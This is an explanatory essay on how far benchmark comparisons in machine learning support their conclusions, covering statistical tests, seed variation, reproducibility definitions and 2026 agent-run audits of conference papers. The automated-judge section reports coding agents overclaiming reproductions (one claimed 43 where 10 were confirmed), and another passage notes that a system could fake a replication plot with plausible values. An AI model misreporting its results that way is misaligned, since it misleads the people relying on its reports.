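# How reliable are experimental conclusions in machine learning? Standards from statistics and evolutionary biology

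## What a comparison of two algorithms claims

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs work out rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them by hand. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots are all built this way. Researchers usually argue for a new method by running it and an older one on the same test and reporting that the new one scored higher. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use a colleague's term, the "iron rule" of the field, for this custom of accepting new techniques largely because they beat the best score so far.

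Machine learning relies this heavily on experiments because most learning algorithms are too complex for formal analysis, as Langley (1988) observed in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, an editorial for the journal *Machine Learning*. Langley was optimistic, arguing that experimenters in this field control the algorithm and often the data as well, which makes it more like physics or chemistry than like astronomy or sociology. In the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence agency that paid for much early AI research, needed a way to tell whether the research it funded was making progress. It began to set concrete tasks, release public training data and score the results on data that the builders had not seen. Most comparisons of algorithms still follow that pattern.

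### One small experiment

Suppose a city library wants to send each question people type into its website to the right department. Staff have labelled each of 10,000 old questions with the department that should have answered it. A researcher splits these at random into 8,000 questions of training data, 1,000 of validation data and 1,000 of test data.

An *algorithm* is a procedure that turns data into a *model*. Each run produces one model, here a program that takes in a question and returns the name of a department. Before each run the researcher chooses the *hyperparameters*, settings that the algorithm does not learn from the data, such as the learning rate, which sets how far the model shifts after each batch of training examples. The researcher trains several models with different settings, compares them on the validation data and keeps the best. That model's validation score is probably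 too high, because the researcher selected the model for its high score, so the test data stay untouched until the end. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, advises using a test set only once.

Many algorithms also make random choices, such as the starting values inside a neural network or the order of the training examples. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices. With another seed, the same algorithm and data give a somewhat different model.

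A score means little without another to compare it with. Langley gave the example of a task in which 90% of the cases belong to one class. A learner that gets 91% right on this task is unimpressive, because always naming that class gets 90%. In the library, the busiest department receives 30% of the questions, so always naming that department gets 30% right. The researcher compares the new method with a *baseline*, the existing method it has to beat. The baseline's model gets 795 of the 1,000 test questions right (79.5%), and the new method's model gets 810 (81.0%), a lead of 15 questions.

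If the researcher publishes the questions, the split and the scoring rule so that others can compete on the same terms, the library's questions become a *benchmark*. Benchmarks often have a public leaderboard. A famous benchmark is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Researchers regard it as solved because current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy.

### The ladder of claims

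The researcher will probably write that the new method "outperforms" the baseline. That can mean at least five things:

1. This model scored higher on these 1,000 questions.
2. This model would also score higher on new questions of the same kind.
3. The new algorithm produces better models on average, over many training runs.
4. The new algorithm is better across datasets, and not only on the library's questions.
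5. The new algorithm is better for the reason its authors give.

Each claim in the list goes further beyond what the researcher observed, but the claims do not form a logical chain. An algorithm can be better on average even though the one model at hand happened to do worse, and an author can be right about why a method helps on one dataset even if it does nothing on others. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who build a similar scheme from the theory of psychological testing, make the same reservation about theirs. They treat a benchmark score as a measurement and hold that any inference beyond it needs extra assumptions, which somebody has to state and support.

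*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) is a much older guide to which evidence supports which claim. It divides the field's statistical questions into nine. Eight concern a single area of application, and they differ in whether the researcher is studying classifiers (models that sort things into classes) or the algorithms that produce them, estimating accuracy or choosing between two candidates, and working with plenty of data or little. The ninth is which of two algorithms does better across several areas.

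The distinction between classifiers and algorithms matters most here, and Dietterich explained it with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one finished classifier into it, so the company wants the best classifier. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter ships the algorithm, because the filter relearns its rules from the messages each user flags. The library is like the instrument maker. The researcher hopes that other people will use the new method on their own data, as the email company's customers do, but the library and the researcher both have to rely on the same 81.0%.

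### What each claim needs

To establish whether the new model scored higher on these questions, researchers need only give both models the same questions, apply the same scoring rule and add up the scores correctly.

To claim that the winner would also win on new questions, the researcher has to treat the 1,000 test questions as a sample from all the questions the library might receive. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for this. The test questions must have played no part in building the models, they must be independent draws from the same source as the future questions, and there must be enough of them. A comparison is easier than an estimate in one respect. Raschka points out that if the test questions are too hard and lower every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same even though all the scores are wrong.

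Statistics can help judge whether there are enough questions. Another thousand questions would give a different score, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For a model that gets about 80% of 1,000 questions right, it is a little over one percentage point. A *confidence interval* uses the standard error to give a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. For the new model's accuracy, the range runs from roughly 78.6% to 83.4%.

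The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference between the two models. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. It increases with the size of the difference and the number of test questions. A study with low power will often miss a real difference, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

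People misread p-values so often that the American Statistical Association issued a statement in 2016, which Williams (2026) reprints in part in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*. The association explained that a p-value is not the probability that there is no difference, and that it does not measure how large or important a difference is. With enough test questions, even a trivial lead becomes significant. In *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, Berrar (2024) considers a classifier that beats another over 44 datasets with a p-value of 0.01. According to Berrar, a repeat of the study has about a 75% chance of giving a significant win again, though many people would guess 99%. Training does not seem to prevent such errors. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence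 intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found them to be widespread even among people with advanced statistical education.

Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for comparing two trained classifiers on a separate test set. The test uses only the questions that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. A significant result supports the claim that one classifier will do better on new questions, but not the claim that the algorithm that trained it is better, however large the test set.

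The reason is that a test score varies from several causes, and a single pair of models reveals only some of them. Dietterich lists four: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, the random choices inside the algorithm, and mistakes in the labels. A larger test set reduces the variation from the choice of test data, but not the variation from the random seed or the training examples, because those are already fixed in the model. To measure that variation, the researcher has to run each algorithm several times and see how much the resulting models differ. If there is enough data, each run can have its own training set. Otherwise the runs have to share examples, so they are no longer independent, and most of Dietterich's paper is about finding tests that still work in that case.

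In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in a text, they trained 100,000 models that shared one neural network design and differed only in the seed. They then paired the models and tested each pair for a significant difference. Since both models in a pair came from the same algorithm, a test suited to comparing algorithms should have found a difference in at most 5% of pairs. It found one in 11% to 34% of them, depending on the task. The significance test was not at fault, because one model in such a pair may really be better than the other. The mistake is to conclude from this that the better model's algorithm is also better. As an example of this mistake, Reimers and Gurevych cite a well-known paper that called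 the winning model of a 2013 image recognition contest the "year's best approach".

Langley expected repeated runs and significance tests to be the exception in machine learning, because the experimenter controls so much. That expectation has held up poorly for neural networks. Yet Williams finds that researchers still address the comparison of algorithms much more rarely than the comparison of finished models. Of five papers that Williams reviewed for a recent leading conference, only one handled its comparison of algorithms satisfactorily. Five papers is a tiny sample, but the review came 28 years after Dietterich's paper.

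Dietterich thought that comparing algorithms across datasets was perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in the field. Williams treats the datasets themselves as a random sample from a wider population of tasks. On that view, the library experiment, with all its 10,000 questions, is a sample of one, which only more datasets can enlarge. Researchers also have to say which population the datasets represent, and this is hard. ImageNet, the benchmark behind many advances in computer vision, has 1,000 classes of image, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that 120 of them are breeds of dog. An ImageNet score therefore depends more on recognizing dog breeds than the phrase "image classification" suggests.

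Dietterich's taxonomy doesn't cover the claim about the reason, because all nine questions concern how accurate something is or which of two things is more accurate. Langley suggested running the system with and without one component and measuring the difference, an idea borrowed from neuroscientists who remove part of a brain to learn what it does. Suppose the new library method has a part that corrects spelling mistakes, and its authors credit the extra 1.5 points to that part. They would need to show at least that the lead shrinks when they remove the spelling part and change nothing else.

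### Hand's doubt about small gains

A real lead can still be worth little in practice. The statistician Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that much of the reported progress in classification was of this kind. Simple methods pick up the large, obvious patterns in the data, so later, more sophisticated methods have little left to gain. Hand compared three error rates on ten randomly chosen datasets: the rate from always predicting the most common class, the rate from linear discriminant analysis (a simple method from the 1930s), and the lowest rate found in a literature search. Linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the improvement from the first rate to the third on every dataset, and more than 90% on seven of them. By the same calculation, the library's baseline already achieves 97% of the new method's improvement over always predicting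 the busiest department.

That way of counting favors old methods, though. A colleague pointed out to Hand that on one of the ten datasets the old method made nearly six times as many errors as the best one (8.3% against 1.4%), even though it had about 91% of the achievable gain. Someone who has to deal with the errors will care about the factor of six. Friedman, in *Comment* (2006), conceded that statistics and machine learning are as prone to fads as other disciplines but held that there had been substantial advances, and Hand agreed in his *Rejoinder* (2006). Later results support Friedman. The reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

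Hand's case is stronger for leads of a point or two, because other effects can easily be larger than that. One is change in the world after the test. Hand had the records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He used early customers to build a simple linear classifier and a more elaborate decision tree, both meant to predict who would fail to repay. The tree was better at first, but its advantage faded at around the 40,000th customer. The bank would have had to wait two years to learn how the early loans turned out, so it could only have started using the tree at about the time the advantage was disappearing. The library's future questions may likewise be "new questions of the same kind" for only a year.

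The other is the effort spent on each method. People who invent a method usually run the comparison themselves, and they know how to get the best out of their own invention. Hand expected this to bias comparisons substantially in favour of new methods, even when everyone is honest. The library's researcher may have spent months adjusting the new method and an afternoon on the baseline, which could account for a difference of 15 questions out of 1,000.

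## Reproducing numbers and replicating conclusions

*Reproducing* a result means obtaining the reported numbers again from the same method and data. A reader who doubts the library's 15-question lead can ask the researcher for the code, data and seeds, run everything again, and check whether the scores are again 795 and 810. *Replicating* a result means reaching the same conclusion again with new runs, new code or new data. The reader could train both methods with new seeds, rewrite the new method from its description, or collect questions from another library, and check whether the new method still scores higher. Reproducing the library's numbers supports only the bottom claim on the ladder, that one model scored higher on these 1,000 questions, and the claims above it need some kind of replication.

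### Conflicting definitions

Researchers define "reproducible" and "replicable" in different ways. The US National Academies, in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), call a result reproducible if repeating the computation with the same data, code and conditions gives consistent results, and replicable if separate studies of the same question, each with its own data, give consistent results. These definitions suit fields in which a second study means new participants. In SCORE, a large check of research in economics, education and psychology, only about half of the results could be replicated (Science Friday, *Why so many studies can't be replicated*, 2026). The definitions suit machine learning less well, because researchers who check a paper there typically use new code and new seeds on the same public benchmark. Such a check changes too much to test reproducibility in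 the Academies' sense, and it doesn't test replicability either because it uses no new data.

Others have used the two words the other way round. *Replicability Is Not Reproducibility* (Drummond, 2009) uses "replicate" for repeating an experiment exactly and "reproduce" for getting the result again after changing something. The Association for Computing Machinery used the words in roughly the same way until 2020, then swapped them to match other sciences, so the meaning of "replicable" in a computing paper can depend on when it was written.

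In *What Does Research Reproducibility Mean?* (2016), Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis distinguish three kinds of reproducibility. *Methods reproducibility* means that researchers describe their procedures and data fully enough for someone else to repeat the work exactly. *Results reproducibility* means that a new study, following the old procedures as closely as possible, gets the same results. *Inferential reproducibility* means that different people draw similar conclusions, either from a new study or from a fresh analysis of the old one. People can agree on every number and still disagree about the inference. For instance, Reimers and Gurevych dispute that the scores in the 2013 image recognition contest identify the year's best approach, though nobody disputes the scores themselves.

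The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen calls a result reproducible if independent researchers, working from whatever documentation the original team shared, draw the same conclusions from the experiment. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition. Gundersen uses the same word for different degrees of agreement. An experiment is *outcome reproducible* if the second run gives identical output. It is *analysis reproducible* if the output differs but the same analysis of it leads to the same conclusion.

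### Right numbers, wrong conclusion, and the reverse

A result can be exactly reproducible and still lead to a false conclusion, as Reimers and Gurevych's pairs of models, which differed only in the seed, show. Anyone who trains such a pair again with the same code, data, seeds, hardware and software should get exactly the same gap in performance. It would still be false to conclude that one model's algorithm is better, because both models use the same algorithm.

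A less artificial case comes from SAI, a company that checks research by having AI systems run the experiments. In July 2026 it published an audit of papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that one of these papers advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In the released model, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as much. Someone who runs that model may well get the published accuracy every time, but this would not support the claim about how few parameters the method trains.

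In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues repeated part of the paper that introduced XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. They completed two of its four experiments. Neither gave the published numbers, but both supported the published conclusion, so the team counted the attempt as a success. For most purposes that is the right judgment, because users of XGBoost care whether it works, not whether its scores match to the third decimal.

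Matching the numbers can even be a bad target. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) give an AI system a paper with one figure blacked out and ask it to run the experiment and redraw the figure. Because a system could produce a convincing plot by typing in plausible values, they grade each attempt on five criteria, including how closely the plot resembles the original and whether the experiment tests what the paper describes.

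### Drummond's case against rerunning code

Drummond wrote when researchers were pressing for authors to submit their code and data with their papers. He objected that an exact rerun omits the changes that make a second experiment worth doing. People repeat an experiment to find out whether the result depended on something incidental, such as the particular apparatus or the habits of one laboratory, and they can only find out by changing those things. Agreement between two experiments is therefore stronger evidence when the experiments differ more. Drummond granted that reruns might catch outright fraud, but thought this a small benefit for the work they would require.

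The library example supports his argument. Rerunning the new method with the same seed and data gives 810 correct answers whether the method really is better, the researcher happened on a lucky seed, or the baseline lost because nobody spent more than an afternoon adjusting it. Getting the same number again therefore can't help anyone choose between these explanations.

One reply is that reruns fail more often than this argument suggests. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* reports that in a 2022 reproducibility challenge, experts failed to reproduce over a third of the papers even though they had the code and data. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study of eight papers on language processing, all with open code and data, that had a success rate of 25%. If a paper's own code and data do not give its reported number, something in the record is missing or wrong.

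Code is also useful to people who never rerun it, since nobody could have noticed the 6.31% from the paper's text. It makes Drummond's preferred kind of test easier as well, because someone who has the code can change the seed or the dataset without rebuilding everything. *Reproducible Research in Computational Science* (Peng, 2011) defended reruns more modestly, as a minimum standard for work that nobody can replicate in full. Such work has become common. SAI estimates that the median cost of fully rerunning one of the ICML papers is about $8,900, and that the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million.

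Attempting a replication without the original code is still useful, because the code may contain a bug that makes the result look better than it should, and rerunning the code would repeat the bug. If nobody can get the result from the written description, the description has probably left out something important.

Drummond seems right that a successful rerun proves very little about the conclusion. That doesn't mean asking for code is wasted effort, and conferences have mostly not treated it that way. NeurIPS, one of the largest, now has a track for reproducibility studies, which should themselves link to archived code.

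### Two counts by hand

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the best-known attempt to count how many papers can be reproduced. Raff tried to reimplement the algorithms in 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%), counting a paper as a success if more than 75% of its experiments supported the conclusion. He chose papers that interested him instead of sampling at random, so the figure describes one capable person's experience over many years, not the literature as a whole. Some of the 93 failures may also be due to his own mistakes and not to problems with the papers.

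Gundersen and colleagues tested reproducibility more systematically. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and spent at most 40 hours on each. They did not contact the authors, because they thought the documentation should contain everything necessary. Raff had sometimes contacted authors, and Gundersen and colleagues report the success rate with such help as 84%. Eight of the 30 papers needed data or hardware that the team could not get. Of the other 22, the team reproduced six fully and five partly. Six failed to reproduce, and the team never obtained a result to compare for the remaining five.

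Their main finding is that six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%) reproduced at least partly, against five of the fifteen that shared only data (33%). If sharing code made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time, so by the usual convention the difference is not quite statistically significant. A paper could also count as a "success" on little evidence, and one did so after the team had completed only one of its ten experiments. More surprisingly, badly documented code did no harm as long as the authors shared it, whereas badly documented data usually meant failure.

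Coakley and colleagues used the results from those 22 papers to estimate how reproducibility has changed. They had a language model read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and record, among other things, whether each shared code and used open data. The share doing both rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Multiplying such shares by the 86% and the 33%, they estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%. They observed the large increase in sharing, but they note that they inferred the increase in reproducibility and did not test it. Replacing the 86% with the 25% from the eight language papers lowers the 2024 estimate to about 25%.

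### Automated checks in 2026

By 2026, *agents* had taken over much of the checking. These are programs in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next. Four projects used them to check recent papers from ICML and NeurIPS.

The largest was a public contest that ran from July 15 to August 2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to test the claims of ICML 2026 papers. Participants published a logbook of each attempt, and an automated judge ruled on the claims (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* counts 1,221 participants, 6,816 logbooks and 35,908 claims.

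SAI's audit covered the 168 papers that ICML selected for talks out of 23,918 submissions. Its agents read each paper, downloaded whatever code, models and data they could find, ran the experiments and compared the results with the text.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, drew 100 empirical papers at random. Their system, AuditOwl, inspects the code behind a paper for discrepancies with the paper. It sometimes runs small checks, but its purpose is to determine whether the code could have produced the published results.

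*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, but to test agents. For each paper, it fixed one central number, a tolerance around it and a budget of computing time before any agent began. Each of four agents then tried every paper once.

| Project | Papers | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| ICML contest | 2,226 | At least one verified claim in 51% of papers; at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%; 266 papers (12%) fully reproduced |
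| SAI audit | 168, with 105 runs completed | More than 40% of claims reproduced in 34 papers; more than 80% in 8 papers |
| AuditOwl | 100, of which 87 had code | 609 discrepancies; code found for every traced result in 8% of papers |
| RECLAIM | 100 | Best agent reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and trained models; 27% without trained models; 15% without code |

### What counted as a failure

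Each project treated missing code differently. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the contest's guide for participating agents, required an independent attempt at reproduction even when the authors had released nothing. RECLAIM puts papers without code in a separate group. In SAI's audit, only 104 of the 168 papers had open code, and 机器之心 complains that the rest escape criticism altogether. This gives authors who fear an audit a reason to withhold their code.

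Even the share of papers with code depends on the counting method. Iversen and colleagues found code for 87% of their NeurIPS 2025 papers. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 687 papers from the same conference and placed 77% in the two groups with code. The figures differ partly because Salunkhe and colleagues set aside theoretical papers and papers whose materials they could not obtain, and counted anything behind a sign-up form as unavailable.

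A second kind of failure is an experiment that never finished. SAI's agents ran into missing files, broken dependencies and code that would not start, and four papers relied on models that their owners had since taken offline. The median paper in the audit had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. When SAI excluded experiments that had not run, had stopped early or had needed more hardware than SAI had, the median rose to between 42% and 50%, so a good part of the apparent failure came from claims that were never fully tested.

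Press reports blurred this distinction. The journalist 程 (2026) wrote in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that 58 of 92 ICML papers could no longer be reproduced. The 92 were the papers with at least five checkable claims, and in 58 of them SAI's agents reproduced no more than 40% of the claims. The article also warns that failure to reproduce is very different from fraud.

The contest's rules told agents to label an attempt "toy" if they could not run the real setup. Some toy attempts have almost no bearing on the paper. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a paper about how language models process long texts in segments by giving a commercial model ten mathematics problems, twice each. The results could not count for or against the paper. Small experiments that follow the paper more closely can also mislead. Abid describes counterexamples that appear only late in a run,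 so short experiments missed them.

Even a contrary result can mean several things. One contestant's *Falsification logbook* declares all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning false. The contestant ran no models, and only spent a few seconds recalculating figures from the paper's own tables. One claim was that performance on a group of tasks drops by 45% as the problems become more complex, but the tables give a drop of about 35%. The authors should correct this error, but a reader who concluded only that models struggle with complex problems would still be right, since performance drops by about a third.

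RECLAIM has the opposite problem. In 76 of its 400 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with, so they could not separate the agent's mistakes from ordinary variation between seeds and machines. They do not say that these papers are wrong, and the evidence is not enough to show it.

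Many attempts to reproduce a result stop failing once the original authors can help. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 74 figures and 59 tables in which authors could answer questions and revise their materials. Human reviewers compared every regenerated plot with the published one and judged them a good match wherever the code ran successfully and within budget. Only ten papers needed a second round. This is an easier test than Raff's, since the agents had the authors' code, but it suggests that many failures elsewhere come from missing information rather than false results.

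### How far to trust an automated judge

Nobody can read 6,816 logbooks closely, so these projects use a language model as the judge for most verdicts. Salunkhe and colleagues tested their judge best. Three people graded 396 runs without seeing the judge's scores, and the judge's "reproduced" verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the humans agreed with and the share of the humans' positive verdicts that the judge also gave, and a perfect score is 1. The judge accepted 73 runs. If it wrongly accepted as many runs as it wrongly rejected, the humans would have rejected about 13 of those 73 and accepted about 13 others.

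That is good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to judge a particular paper. It is still much better than relying on the agents' own claims. The agents claimed 128 reproductions in total, and one claimed 43 when the judge confirmed only 10 of its runs.

Eleven researchers examined 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial findings are also counted, so its findings are usually sound. The check did not measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed, so a paper in which it found nothing could still have serious problems.

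A harder problem in the contest is that a judge can grade each logbook correctly and still give contradictory verdicts on the same paper. Abid reports 242 papers on which independent teams reached conflicting results. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the contestant in second place, went through the public records and found 405 claims that the same judge model, GLM-5.2, had marked both verified and falsified.

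In the commenter's example, the claim was a mathematical statement about a range of values that included its endpoint, two thirds. ProCreations tested the endpoint at 60 network sizes, and the statement failed there. Another contestant tested four values well inside the range, at three sizes, and the statement held. That contestant also saw a miss close to the endpoint but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks, and each contained evidence for its verdict. But a universal statement that fails at one point is false, so the two verdicts do not deserve equal weight. The commenter rightly concluded that a verdict describes the evidence in the logbook rather than the paper itself.

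In addition to using the judge, the organisers at Hugging Face reviewed the winning logbooks by hand. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers also rechecked every claimed falsification, and Abid says that some of these turned out to be mistaken.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging these percentages into one success rate for machine learning would be misleading, because the threshold for success can change the result substantially. For the 22 papers that Gundersen and colleagues studied, the rate is 27% if only full success counts and 50% if partial success also counts. Excluding the five papers that produced no result raises the 50% to 65%. In the ICML contest, the rate is 12% if all of a paper's claims must be verified and 51% if one is enough.

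The studies also sampled different kinds of papers. Raff chose papers that interested him, Gundersen and colleagues chose the most cited papers from a decade ago, and SAI chose the small fraction of a conference's papers that had been selected for talks. Salunkhe and colleagues chose about equal numbers of papers from each of their three groups, although papers without code made up only 13% of those they had sorted. They also excluded experiments that needed a lot of computing.

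When agents try to reproduce results, the success rate depends on the agent. On the same 100 papers, with the same instructions and budgets, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 results and MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced 10. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini because of the cost. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time, so many ended long before a determined person would have given up.

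## Chance differences and how to measure them

The library's new method got 15 more questions right than the baseline. The two methods may be equally good, and the difference due to chance. To judge how plausible that is, the researcher has to know what could have come out differently, and by how much.

### Where the variation comes from

A modern list of causes is longer than Dietterich's:

| Source of variation | In the library experiment | What reduces it |
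|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Another 1,000 questions would give other scores | More test questions |
| Training data | Another 8,000 questions would give another model | Repeated runs, each on newly drawn training data |
| Seed | Other starting values would give another model | Repeated runs with new seeds |
| Hyperparameter search | Another search could settle on other settings | Repeating the search in every run |
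| Sampled answers | A language model may answer the same question differently each time | Several answers to each question |
| Hardware and software | Another machine may round numbers differently | Repeated runs on varied machines |

As the last row shows, a computer does not always repeat a training run exactly. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run. Because it rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total, and training can magnify the difference. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reviews the evidence. Pham and colleagues found that hardware and software effects alone could change a model's overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and its accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one number inside a network by the smallest amount the machine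 could represent led to substantially different performance.

So fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable, and even when it does, the luck of that seed remains.

The effects of different sources of chance variation don't simply add up. Removing one source may hardly reduce the total variation, because any of the others is enough to change the course of training.

Many published comparisons are based on a single run, and some have failed to replicate. Two systems for finding names in text had published scores of 90.94 and 91.21. When Reimers and Gurevych trained both repeatedly with different seeds, the system with the lower published score did better. Coakley and Gundersen also quote Bouthillier and colleagues, who tested image classifiers in 2019 and called conclusions from a single seed "brittle" because another seed would often reverse them.

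### The library's 15 questions

The two library models answered the same 1,000 questions. Suppose both were right on 750 and both were wrong on 145. Only the new model was right on 60, and only the baseline was right on 45, so they differed on 105.

To get the standard error of the lead, score each question +1 if only the new model was right, −1 if only the baseline was right, and 0 otherwise. The average is 15/1,000, or 0.015. The *variance*, a measure of spread, is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average:

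105/1,000 − 0.015² ≈ 0.105

The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by the number of questions:

√(0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 percentage point

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from −0.5 to +3.5 points. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with the two models being equally good. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion, with a p-value of about 0.17.

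A reader who has only the two published scores can't do this calculation. Each score has a standard error of about 1.25 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.24² + 1.28²), or about 1.8 points. Pairing reduces it to 1.0 because the models mostly get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction and recommends publishing the correlation between the two models' question-by-question scores. With that correlation (0.67 in the library's case), a reader can calculate the paired standard error from the two separate ones.

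### More runs or more questions

The interval from −0.5 to +3.5 concerns two particular models, but the researcher wants to recommend an algorithm. Call a model's accuracy over all the questions the library could ever receive its true accuracy. Suppose that true accuracy varies from one training run to the next, for either algorithm, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and here it is roughly how far a typical run falls from the average). Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so the standard error for comparing the algorithms is

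√(1.02² + 0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.5 points

The lead is now only about one standard error. Two equally good algorithms would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time.

If the researcher trains each algorithm *k* times and averages the scores, the two 0.8² terms shrink to 0.8²/*k*. The first term depends on the number of test questions. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

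| Test questions | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.53 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 4,000 | 1.24 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

A lead of 1.5 points is significant when its standard error is below about 0.77. Reaching that requires both more than 1,000 questions and more than one run of each algorithm.

The table slightly understates the benefit of extra runs. Two equally accurate models from the same algorithm will still miss different questions, and averaging over many runs evens this out, so part of the 1.02 shrinks as well. The rest comes from questions that consistently suit one algorithm better than the other. Because models from different seeds miss different questions, their scores on one test set also vary more than their true accuracies do.

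The table is too optimistic if all the runs share the same training data. Changing only the seed does not show how the results would differ with another sample of 8,000 questions, or if the hyperparameter search had settled on other values. Researchers often hold the data and hyperparameters fixed to keep an experiment tidy, but then the same chance effects influence every run. It is better to randomize as much as possible afresh for each run.

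The 0.8 is an assumption, and real values differ so widely that a researcher can't safely take the number from someone else's experiment. Coakley and Gundersen trained a small image classifier, ResNet20, with 100 different seeds. After 200 passes through the training data, the best and worst models were 1.18 points apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. After ten passes, they were 11 points apart.

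### How many runs are enough

The problem first became notorious in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Early luck affects which experiences the program later learns from, so separate runs can produce very different results. Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, studied this on standard tasks such as making a simulated cheetah run. They ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms. According to Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and so had Henderson and colleagues' own paper.

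There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will show larger differences between the groups than others. The demonstration therefore shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do.

Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each of several algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari video games. For one algorithm, SPR, the median score from five runs differed from the median over all 100 by 0.03. SPR's average improvement over a rival was 0.08, so the error from using five runs was more than a third of the improvement. They estimated that this benchmark needs closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that researchers had commonly believed were enough. They acknowledge that this is more than most research projects can manage.

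Many researchers can do only about three runs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a cautious procedure for them. The researcher trains the baseline and the new version with the same three seeds and calculates the difference between them for each seed. A *bootstrap* repeatedly draws three values from those differences, with replacement, and uses the averages of these draws to give a confidence interval. A second test compares the actual average with the averages obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. The procedure allows a claim of improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and the second test gives a p-value below 0.05.

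Du tried it on small changes to image and news classifiers, with average gains of 0.6 to 1.8 points. Both news results were significant under ordinary t-tests (p-values of 0.03 and 0.003), but no result was significant under the new procedure. No result could have been with only three seeds, though Du presents this as healthy caution. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so three seeds give eight equally likely patterns of signs. Even if the new method does better on all three seeds, two of the eight patterns (all positive and all negative) are that extreme, so the p-value can't fall below 2/8, or 0.25.

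The procedure needs at least six seeds, not five as Du writes, because by the same arithmetic the smallest possible p-value with five is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study also does not establish that the t-tests were wrong, since its only check for false alarms compared identical programs with identical seeds, which gave a difference of exactly zero. The more useful evidence is how much single runs differed from the average. One change to an image classifier gained 0.32 points in a single run and 0.93 on average over three. Another gained 1.88 in a single run and 1.02 on average.

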